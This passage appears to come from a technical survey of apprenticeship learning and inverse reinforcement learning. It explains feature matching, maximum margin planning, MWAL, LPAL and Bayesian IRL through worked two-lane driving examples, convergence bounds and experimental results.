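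In this case the learner can recover the driver's behaviour from the mixture. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, use a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire to convert any mixture into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy takes each action in proportion to the mixture's discounted visits to that state-action pair. Here those visits are $\tfrac13\cdot 2 = \tfrac23$ for staying in the left lane and $\tfrac23\cdot 1 = \tfrac23$ for leaving it. The new policy therefore leaves the left lane with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays in the right lane, as the hesitant driver does.

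But other policies fit the same totals. A driver who changes lanes at every step is in the left lane at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$ discounted visits and leaves $\tfrac23$ for the right lane. If the loop started from this policy, it would stop immediately and return that policy. Ziebart and colleagues criticise the method because many policies and mixtures can match the expert's features, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing between them.

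The choice makes no difference if the reward depends only on the lane. It does matter if the true reward also penalises lane changes, because the driver who swerves at every step makes a discounted total of 2 changes, three times the hesitant driver's 2/3. A designer who wants the learner to avoid swerving has to include lane changes among the features.

### A simpler version, and how fast it converges

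Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program, called the projection method. The learner keeps one point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of its current mixture, and uses the difference $\mu(\pi_E)-\bar\mu$ as the weights. It finds the optimal policy under those weights, draws the line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's point, and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on that line closest to the expert's. On the two-lane road, $\bar\mu$ matches the expert's point exactly after one step, which moves it two-thirds of the way from (2, 0) to (1, 1).

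Zahavy and colleagues recognised this as the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. It minimises the squared distance to the expert's point over the region of feature expectations that any policy or mixture of policies can achieve. Projecting directly onto that region would require a list of its corners, and there can be one for each deterministic policy. A 128 by 128 grid with four actions has $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies. Frank–Wolfe needs only the corner furthest in a given direction, which an ordinary MDP solver can find.

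Both versions provably stop after a limited number of rounds, of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor as long as that distance is above $\epsilon$. This factor is close to 1 when $\epsilon$ is small, so halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples the bound on the number of rounds. Zahavy and colleagues improved on this with "away steps", which remove weight from policies that joined the mixture early and no longer help. With these steps, halving $\epsilon$ adds only a fixed number of rounds.

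The learner also has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a finite number $m$ of runs. Abbeel and Ng prove that the imitation gap is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, but not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. The bound is very conservative. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, and the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee a gap of at most 10 with 95 per cent confidence.

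### A grid with hidden rewards and a simulated motorway

The grid experiment used the same settings and needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Each block had a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its attempts failed and resulted in a random move. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy, and the learner didn't see the reward.

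The method approached the expert's performance after a few recorded runs, and needed fewer still if the learner knew in advance which blocks had rewards. One alternative, which copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, required far more demonstrations. Two others used a single rule for each block, based on how often the expert had taken each action there. They did better than plain copying at first but never reached the expert's level, because one rule per block can't express a good route.

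The comparison favours the new method in one respect. Abbeel and Ng scored the method by the best policy on its final list, and picking that policy requires the true reward. A learner without the true reward would have to use the mixture of policies or have a person choose one. The experiment also doesn't test how well the method tolerates poor experts, since this expert was optimal.

The driving simulator comes closer to that. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each:

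| Style | What the driver did |
|---|---|
| Nice | avoided collisions above all, then preferred lanes further to the right |
| Nasty | hit as many cars as possible |
| Right lane nice | kept to the right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars |
| Right lane nasty | drove off the road on the right, returning to hit cars |
| Middle lane | stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars |

After 30 rounds for each style, Abbeel and Ng looked through the resulting policies and picked one per style. They report that the learner reproduced the character of every style. The inferred weights mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. For the driver who ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was 0.01 and the weight on the middle lane was 0.81.

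The numerical match was looser in places. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the discounted time in the middle lane and the learner 32 per cent, and the learner collided slightly more often than the demonstrator. A single policy picked by eye needn't match as closely as the best mixture, and the demonstrator's own figures came from one recording. The nasty style also shows how little the method assumes about the expert, since the learner tries to match driving that is terrible by any ordinary standard.

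### From one task to many maps

Ratliff and colleagues wanted to plan routes for outdoor robots. These robots typically have one subsystem that detects terrain, such as slopes and vegetation, and another that finds the lowest-cost path across a map. Engineers connected the two by hand-tuning the cost of each kind of terrain. Ratliff and colleagues wanted weights that would work on new maps with new starting points and destinations. Abbeel and Ng's mixture of policies is of little use for this because it is specific to the map on which the learner found it.

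Their training data therefore consist of $n$ separate planning problems, each with its own states, transition probabilities, features and demonstrated route. One set of weights has to serve all of them. With rewards in place of their costs, write $\mu_i(\pi)$ for the feature totals of policy $\pi$ in problem $i$, and $\mu_i^E$ for those of the demonstration. A loss $L_i(\pi)$ measures how far the policy departs from the demonstration. In path planning, for instance, it can count the places that the planner visits and the teacher didn't. The program is

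$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\;\; \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i^E + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\big[\,w\cdot\mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi)\,\big] \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Without the terms $\zeta_i$, the constraint requires the demonstration to score higher than every other policy by a margin at least as large as that policy's loss. A route that strays into one extra square only has to score a little worse, while a completely different route has to score much worse. Keeping the weights small stops the program from meeting these margins by scaling up the reward.

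The slack variables $\zeta_i$ allow a demonstration to miss its margin, or to score lower than another policy, with a penalty that the designer sets through $C$. They also bound the loss of the learner's plan, which is the optimal plan under $w$. That plan scores at least as well as the demonstration, but its score plus its loss can't exceed the demonstration's score plus $\zeta_i$, so its loss is at most $\zeta_i$. If a problem needs no slack, the learner's plan for it has zero loss.

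### What slack does for a hesitant driver

The two-lane road shows how this tolerance works. Suppose the loss is 1 for each discounted visit to a state-action pair that the demonstrator never uses. The decisive driver's feature totals are (1, 1). Staying in the left lane forever gives totals of (2, 0) and a loss of 2, so the right lane's weight must exceed the left lane's by at least 2. Changing lanes at every step imposes the same requirement. The smallest weights that satisfy it are −1 for the left lane and +1 for the right.

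The hesitant driver can't meet the required margin under any weights. Changing lanes at every step gives the same totals, (4/3, 2/3), but incurs a loss of 2/3 because it involves leaving the right lane, which this driver never does. Two policies with identical totals score the same under any lane weights, so this demonstration always needs a slack of at least 2/3. The slack needed is exactly 2/3 whenever the preference for the right lane, $w_R - w_L$, is between −1 and 2.

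Now the program gets one demonstration from each driver. Within that range, the hesitant driver's slack doesn't depend on the weights, so only the decisive driver influences the preference. The program again returns −1 and +1 when $C$ is 2 or more.

But if both demonstrations come from the hesitant driver, the program returns zero weights, because a preference in either direction would raise the objective without reducing the slack. On this road, slack prevents an imperfect demonstration from spoiling what the program learns from a good one, but it doesn't let the program infer the preference that an observer would see in the hesitant driver's move to the right. To infer that preference, a method needs some account of how drivers make mistakes.

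### Training by repeated planning

The maximum over policies makes the program awkward to solve because a constraint that contains a maximum doesn't yet make a proper quadratic program, as Shkurti explains in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*. Ratliff and colleagues replace the maximum with its dual problem, a minimum over value functions. The number of constraints then grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and training examples. But the program is still at least as hard to solve as the linear program for a single MDP, and for many maps it is too big for general-purpose software.

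Their practical algorithm avoids this program. At the best solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as its constraint requires, so they substitute that value into the objective and minimise over $w$ alone. The resulting function is convex but has kinks, and where it has no gradient they use a substitute called a subgradient. In the simplest case, one update works as follows:

1. In each training map, add the loss to the current reward and find the best plan for the sum.
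2. Subtract the plan's feature totals from the demonstration's.
3. Average these differences over the maps and move the weights a small step in that direction, while also shrinking the weights slightly.

Adding the loss raises the scores of routes that differ from the demonstration, so the planner finds the alternative whose score most needs lowering. If that route crosses more grass than the teacher's did, the update lowers the score for crossing grass. The designer can also restrict the weights, for example to penalize one kind of terrain at least twice as heavily as another.

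The weights approach the best solution quickly with a small constant step, but they may keep moving around near it. If the steps shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the update number, the weights converge to the solution itself, but more slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues also prove a result for a learner that gets its maps one at a time, plans a route on each and then sees the correct one. Suppose some weights $w^*$ would have met every margin without slack, and the features in each state have a Euclidean length of at most 1. With a suitably chosen penalty on the weights, the learner's total loss over $n$ maps is at most

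$$\|w^*\|_2\,\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}.$$

The average loss per map therefore falls towards zero, with a bound of about $0.24\,\|w^*\|_2$ after 100 maps and $0.03\,\|w^*\|_2$ after 10,000. This result doesn't cover the imperfect demonstrations that motivated the slack variables, because it requires a single reward under which every demonstration is optimal by a margin. Without such a reward, the guarantee is weaker and compares the learner with the best weights available.

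### Roads, trees and helicopter scans

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into square cells, with paths moving to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The planner was A\*, a standard algorithm for finding optimal paths. In the first experiment, the features came from the colours in a satellite image, and the learner saw a single example route in one region. It planned routes along roads in a different region after seeing a route that followed a road, and routes through trees after seeing one that kept to the trees, as if to hide.

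The second experiment used laser scans of the ground taken from a helicopter. In new regions, the learned paths often matched the teacher's closely. The paths that differed still followed roads and avoided buildings and grass.

One of the two alternatives was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from local features and the direction and distance of the goal. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete paths were poor. If errors were independent, even 85 per cent accuracy would give only about a 4 per cent chance of getting twenty moves in a row right. For the other, a person labelled regions as low, medium or high cost, and the learner fitted a cost map to these labels. This person could retrain the map and check the result, and had already seen the costs found by maximum margin planning. The maps looked right, but the planned paths were clearly worse. Small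 errors in relative cost can send a planner down a different route, and labelling regions one by one doesn't test for this.

These experiments measured similarity to the teacher's route. Nobody measured whether the routes were good for the robot, and the method does not guarantee that they are.

### Performance or similarity

Abbeel and Ng guarantee a return close to the expert's under the true reward, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The learner may still behave quite differently from the expert. Ratliff and colleagues guarantee behaviour close to the demonstration, as measured by a loss that the designer picks. They don't assume that a true reward exists, and they use the weights to produce similar plans. Their guarantee is strongest when the expert is nearly optimal under some reward of the chosen form.

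Ratliff and colleagues argued that feature matching makes the stronger assumptions, because it suits an agent that acts near-optimally in an MDP and whose feature totals the learner can nearly match. A near match does have to be possible, but Abbeel and Ng's proof doesn't assume that the expert is near-optimal. Some mixture of deterministic policies can reproduce the feature expectations of any policy in the learner's MDP, good or bad. Matching can fail if the expert does something that the learner's model of the world rules out.

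Maximum margin planning does depend on near-optimality in practice, according to Ziebart and colleagues. They argue that it runs into difficulty when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens with imperfect people or incomplete models. They compared it with a probability model of their own on taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Over 7,403 test trips, the predicted routes shared this much of their distance with the driver's actual route:

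| Method | Shared distance |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% |
| Ziebart and colleagues' model | 78.8% |

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) supports the same conclusion with a much larger comparison, which measured how often each method predicted a traveller's entire route correctly. With a simple linear reward, the margin method scored 42.4 per cent for car trips, slightly below the 42.7 per cent of a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. Two methods with probability models of the traveller reached about 45 per cent. For two-wheelers, the margin method beat the hand-designed rule by 46.9 to 44.8 per cent. The paper says the margin method became less popular because it is not robust to real-world noise.

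Margin methods can still work with some imperfect teachers. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) developed the approach further in *Learning to search*, where they had to deal with imperfect demonstrations and reported hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain. However, slack shows only that a demonstration missed its margin, and a careless driver, a missing feature and a road closure absent from the map can all produce the same amount of slack. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead require a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short.

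### Hand-chosen features and a planner in the loop

Both methods leave the choice of features to the designer. Abbeel and Ng named automatic feature construction and non-linear rewards as important open problems. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended maximum margin planning with boosting, which builds a complicated function from simple ones, so that the program could add features during training.

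Both methods also solve a planning problem every time they revise the weights. Abbeel and Ng solve an MDP in each round, and maximum margin planning needs a new plan for every training map at every update. This is practical when a fast planner exists. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues write in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an overview of the project, that any planner that minimises a cost over paths is suitable. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* still counts this as the method's advantage at the scale of a road network, because the probability models need more computation than a search for the best path. Without a fast planner, planning can take most of the computing time. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a linear program over visit rates might also find the policy, and other researchers worked out this idea in 2008.

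## Games and a second linear program, 2007–2008: doing better than the expert

A learner that matches a poor driver's feature expectations also drives poorly, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee bounds its return from above and below. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed the upper bound. Its guarantee holds for any expert, good or bad, but the designer has to know which features are desirable. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turned the same problem into a single linear program.

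### Playing against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire keep the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each feature now lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so raising one feature while holding the others fixed never lowers the reward.

The learner doesn't know the weights, so Syed and Schapire imagine an opponent who chooses them. The learner picks a policy or a mixture of policies. The opponent then picks the weights that make this choice look worst in comparison with the expert. The learner's best guaranteed lead is

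$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and $v^*$ is its value. The true weights can't be worse for the learner than the opponent's choice, so a learner that plays perfectly earns at least $J(\pi_E) + v^*$.

That is useful because $v^*$ is never negative, whatever the expert does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent moves first. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and its optimal policy does at least as well as the expert's. The value is positive whenever some policy collects more of every feature than the expert.

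On the two-lane road, suppose the designer is sure that the right lane is better but doesn't know whether the left lane is neutral or a nuisance. One feature is 0 in the left lane and 1 in the right. The other is −1/2 in the left lane and 1 in the right. The hesitant driver makes 4/3 discounted visits to the left lane and 2/3 to the right, and a learner that switches at once makes 1 to each:

| | Left lane neutral (0, 1) | Left lane a nuisance (−1/2, 1) |
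|---|---|---|
| Hesitant driver | 2/3 | 0 |
| Learner that switches at once | 1 | 1/2 |
| Learner's lead | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The opponent puts all the weight on the neutral version, which leaves the learner a lead of 1/3. No policy does better, because every run starts in the left lane, so discounted visits to the right lane can total at most 1. The value of the game is therefore 1/3, and the learner beats the hesitant driver by at least that much if the true reward is any weighted average of the two features.

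### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve a zero-sum game, but the usual one needs a column for every deterministic policy, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had published in 1999 for games too large to write out. They called the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. With $k$ features and $T$ rounds, it works as follows:

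1. Give all features the same weight.
2. Find the optimal policy $\pi$ for the reward that these weights define.
3. Compute the policy's feature expectations and compare them with the expert's.
4. Update every weight by the rule below, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2. After $T$ rounds, return a mixture that gives each round's policy the same probability.

The update rule is

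$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\,\beta^{\,[(1-\gamma)(\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(\pi_E))+2]/4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

The constants 2 and 4 only keep the exponent between 0 and 1. Since $\beta$ is less than 1, features on which the learner trails the expert gain weight relative to those on which it leads, so later policies concentrate on the features that earlier ones neglected. A single round's policy may do well on some features and poorly on others, but the mixture does well under every choice of weights.

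Suppose the learner plans exactly and the recordings are long enough that cutting them off makes no difference. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon$$

provided that the number of rounds $T$ and the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{81\ln k}{2\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{18}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

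Errors in planning weaken the bound gradually, as do features that can't represent the true reward exactly.

The bound on the number of rounds now grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows roughly with $k\ln k$. Going from 64 features to 128 adds a sixth to the new bound and more than doubles the old one. The number of demonstrations required by the formula also falls, from about 100,000 to about 14,000 in the earlier example with 64 features. Syed and Schapire didn't count this reduction as an advantage of their algorithm, because they believed the same analysis would work for the older one.

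### What the designer has to know

The bonus $v^*$ comes from the designer's claim that every feature is good, and the demonstrations don't correct that claim if it is false. If the designer of the two-lane example gets both signs wrong, the features favour the left lane. The learner stays there forever, with a calculated lead of 2/3 over the hesitant driver. But if the right lane is really worth 1 and the left lane 0, the learner earns nothing and the driver earns 2/3. The theorem doesn't apply, because no non-negative weighting of the reversed features gives the true reward.

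A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves that an optimal learner must then match the expert exactly on that feature. The learner can't do worse than the expert on either version, and doing better on one would mean doing worse on the other.

When the two features are the right lane and its negative, the learner's choice depends on which has the larger weight. If the right lane does, the learner switches to it at once, leading the expert by 1/3 on the right lane and trailing by 1/3 on its negative. If the negative does, the learner stays in the left lane, trailing by 2/3 on the right lane and leading by 2/3 on its negative. Staying shifts the balance of the weights twice as far as switching does, so over many rounds the learner switches at once about two-thirds of the time. The 2004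 method finds the same mixture.

How far the learner can surpass the expert therefore depends on how much the designer already knows. With a single feature, the designer has specified the reward completely and the learner solves an ordinary MDP. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the value of the game is zero, because all policies have the same total of discounted visits and extra visits to one pair mean fewer to another. The learner then has to reproduce the expert's entire occupancy measure, which became the aim of adversarial training in 2016. Some later methods surpass the expert by using people's rankings of demonstrations instead of a designer's knowledge of the features.

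The scale of the features matters as well as their signs. Syed gives the example of measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. The task is the same, but the larger numbers can change the weights the opponent chooses and therefore the learner's policy.

MWAL also needs a model of the world to plan with. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the transition probabilities from the expert's runs. The learner treats any state-action pair the expert rarely visited as a dead end, so it can't improve on the expert by taking routes the expert seldom took. When the probabilities are estimated this way, the number of runs required grows with at least the cube of the number of states.

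### Learning from a reckless driver

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulator with a three-lane motorway. The simulator's three features rewarded speed, avoiding contact with other cars and staying on the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed without regard for collisions. A "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and steered off the road on purpose. For comparison, they ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method on the same demonstrations.

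| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts closely. MWAL more than halved the fast expert's collisions but kept the same speed, even though slowing down would have avoided more collisions. Syed explains that the opponent could put all the weight on speed, which would make any slower learner do worse than the expert.

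The last row comes from a version that has no demonstrations and maximises its return under the worst weights. Its results match those of the learner trained on the bad expert's demonstrations, so the features account for all of that learner's improvement. The hesitant driver's demonstration was also unnecessary, because both features in that example favour the right lane and the learner would have switched at once without it. Demonstrations affect the policy when the features conflict, as speed and safety do here, because the expert's totals set a minimum for each feature.

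### Visit counts as the unknowns

Abbeel and Ng suggested a linear program with visit rates as its unknowns, but expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small MDPs. Four years later, Syed and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning). The field thus returned to linear programs after the quadratic programs of 2004 and 2006.

The choice of unknowns is what makes the problem linear. A policy's return isn't a linear function of its action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state depends on the product of many earlier choices. It is a linear function of the occupancy measure. Syed and colleagues also let the features depend on actions and call them basis rewards, $R_1,\dots,R_k$. With $J_i(\pi_E)$ for the expert's return under $R_i$, which the learner estimates from recorded runs, the program is

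$$\max_{B,\,x}\; B \quad\text{subject to}\quad B \le \sum_{s,a} R_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) - J_i(\pi_E) \;\text{ for every } i,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = D(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s|s',a)\,x(s',a) \;\text{ for every } s, \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The first line makes $B$ the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any basis reward. This is also the learner's lead under the worst weights, because a weighted average of leads can't be lower than the smallest of them. The second line contains the flow constraints, which ensure that some policy could produce the visit counts.

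Syed and colleagues prove that policies and solutions of the flow constraints match one to one, apart from what a policy does in states it never reaches. To get the policy from the visit counts, the learner divides:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

The proof has to show that no other visit counts are consistent with this policy. If there were two solutions, the starting-state terms would cancel in their difference, so a discounted step would leave the difference unchanged. But a discounted step multiplies the difference's total absolute size by at most $\gamma$, which is less than 1, so the difference must be zero.

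For the two-lane example with the hesitant driver, the program returns one visit to "left lane, switch", one to "right lane, stay" and none to the other two pairs. The smallest lead is 1/3, as before. Dividing each pair's visits by the total visits to its lane gives the decisive driver's policy.

LPAL solves directly for a policy, whereas the linear programs of 2000 solved for a reward. It doesn't infer a reward or plan for one reward guess after another. The only information it needs about the expert is the totals, but it also requires explicit transition probabilities. It returns a single policy instead of a mixture.

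### Faster, but sometimes worse

Syed and colleagues compared the running times of LPAL and MWAL on grids like Abbeel and Ng's, with one basis reward per region. The experts were optimal, and the learners received the experts' exact totals. They timed each learner until it reached 95 per cent of the expert's return. On the 128-by-128 grid with 64 regions, LPAL took about 80 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL about 308. On a 256-by-256 grid, with more than 250,000 state-action pairs, they took about 589 and 1,470 seconds.

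The difference was greatest when there were many basis rewards. On a 48-by-48 grid, raising the number of regions from 64 to 2,304 increased LPAL's time from 9 to 11 seconds. The MWAL version that was fastest with 64 regions went from 35 seconds to 1,402.

Optimal experts are the easy case, so Syed and colleagues also built three mediocre ones for the driving simulator. Each was the best possible driver for one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. The fast expert, for example, had 1.1 collisions and 10 off-road events per second. When the true reward was the one at which the expert excelled, both algorithms equalled the expert. When the true weights were random, the average returns over 10,000 draws were:

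| Expert | Expert's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Most of these averages are higher than 6.7, the most any policy could average if the weights added up to 1, so the random weights evidently didn't add up to 1. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the sum of each policy's three basis returns.

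Both algorithms beat every expert, and MWAL beat LPAL each time, although their guarantees are the same. Each expert was optimal on one basis reward, so a policy's smallest lead over the expert across the basis rewards could be at most zero. Many policies reach that maximum, and LPAL does not favor the better ones.

The same thing can happen on the two-lane road if one basis reward is 1 in both lanes and the other is 0 in the left lane and 1 in the right. Every policy ties with the expert on the constant reward, so $B$ can't exceed zero. LPAL may return the hesitant driver's policy, or any other policy with at least 2/3 of a visit to the right lane. MWAL always keeps some weight on the other reward, so its policy in every round switches to the right lane at once. If the true reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, MWAL always earns 1, while LPAL may earn only 2/3.

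Syed later proposed an explanation for MWAL's advantage. Under certain conditions, the multiplicative-weights method maximises the smallest lead, then the next smallest, and so on. Syed proves this for games where the leads at that solution all differ, but only speculates that it explains the driving results.

### A guess at the reward instead of a list of features

Both algorithms require a list of basis rewards that can represent the true reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, replace the list with a single guess, $\hat R$, which may be wrong. They look for a reward $R$ that is close to the guess and under which the expert is nearly optimal:

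$$\min_{R}\;\alpha\,\|R-\hat R\|_2^2 + \Big[\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_E)\Big].$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return under $R$, scaled by $1-\gamma$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the guess relative to the demonstrations. The learner adopts a policy that is optimal for the chosen reward.

One of their tests models a shop that can hold 15 units of a product and faces an average demand of 10 per period. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding one costs 0.5, and selling one brings in 15. The best policy restocks to 14 units. The expert behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it kept too little in stock. Junca and Leiva gave the learner guesses of 4 for the ordering cost, 2 for the holding cost and 14 for the sale price. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the learned policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

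This is a favourable case, because the guess was closer to the truth than the expert's apparent beliefs were. In another test the guess was exactly right, and the learner outperformed the expert for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5. The guess has almost no influence when $\alpha$ is near 0, so something else must explain part of the gain. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than Syed and Schapire's, since it bounds the learner's result under the inferred reward and not under the true one.

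### Restricting what counts as a correct answer

Developers of language models often train them on example answers from experts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is behavioural cloning with a whole answer as the action. The usual guarantee for it assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known class. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the true reward, the rule for scoring answers, belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal{R}$, and they allow any demonstrator. A maths problem may have millions of correct solutions, and describing what makes one correct is easier than modelling which one a particular person will write.

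They show that cloning can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two candidate rules. Under the first, only the answer 0 is correct, and under the second, both 0 and 1 are. The first rule is true, and the demonstrator always answers 0. Both rules fit the data, so a policy that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible may still answer 1 to every question outside the training set.

Their own method keeps a weight for each candidate rule and gives the answer whose supporting rules have the largest total weight. In the example, both rules support 0 and only one supports 1, so it always answers 0. After each question, it receives a correct answer from the demonstrator but no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. It then discards every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

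If the demonstrator is always correct, this learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, while the total weight starts at $|\mathcal{R}|$ and never rises.

Joshi and colleagues learned of Syed and Schapire's paper while preparing their own. They believe that MWAL, with each candidate rule treated as a feature, already solves the problem using a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon^2$. Their own method goes through the data only once, and needs a number proportional to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\epsilon$ when the demonstrator is optimal. When the demonstrator is imperfect, it guarantees a return close to the demonstrator's, without a bonus like $v^*$.

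The results are theoretical so far. A scoring model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32N}$ versions, so the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $N$. But a direct implementation would have to keep a separate weight for every version. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation would work better than ordinary fine-tuning.

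## Probability models of the expert, 2007–2012: mistakes with a known pattern

Ratliff and colleagues let a demonstration miss its margin, but they did not model how an expert with a given reward makes mistakes. From 2007 onwards, several researchers did, using a formula for the probability of each action, including mistaken ones. A learner can then compare rewards by their likelihood, which is the probability that an expert with a given reward would have produced the demonstration. One wrong turn could rule out a reward under the linear programs of 2000, but under these models it only lowers the reward's likelihood, and a mistake that loses little reward lowers it less.

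Most of these models describe a soft-optimal expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Such an expert often takes a route that is a few seconds slower than the best one, but rarely takes one that is an hour slower.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who is trying to maximise a reward $R$ and whose policy doesn't change over time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The expert's action probabilities are

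$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $\alpha$ expresses how much confidence the designer has in the expert. Given the reward, each choice is independent of the others, so the likelihood of a recording is the product of these probabilities over its state-action pairs.

The designer also supplies a prior, a probability for each reward before any data arrive. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the task. If most states probably have no reward, a prior concentrated near zero is better. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

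$$P(R|\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} P(a|s,R).$$

Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and the posterior gives each one a probability. Ng and Russell's linear program of 2000 needed a tie-breaking rule to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir show that this rule is a special case of their own method. If the expert is optimal and the learner sees the whole policy, the linear program returns the most probable reward under a prior that peaks sharply at zero.

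A learner still has to choose one policy, and the best choice is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward.

Computing that mean exactly is too hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders through a grid of possible rewards:

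1. Start at a random reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal there. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are so similar.
4. Move to the neighbour if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

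The tests used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method inferred rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did, and the resulting policies lost less return. Neither expert made mistakes according to the method's formula, so the tests show some tolerance for other kinds of expert. But they compared the method only with Ng and Russell's, which assumes that the expert makes no mistakes.

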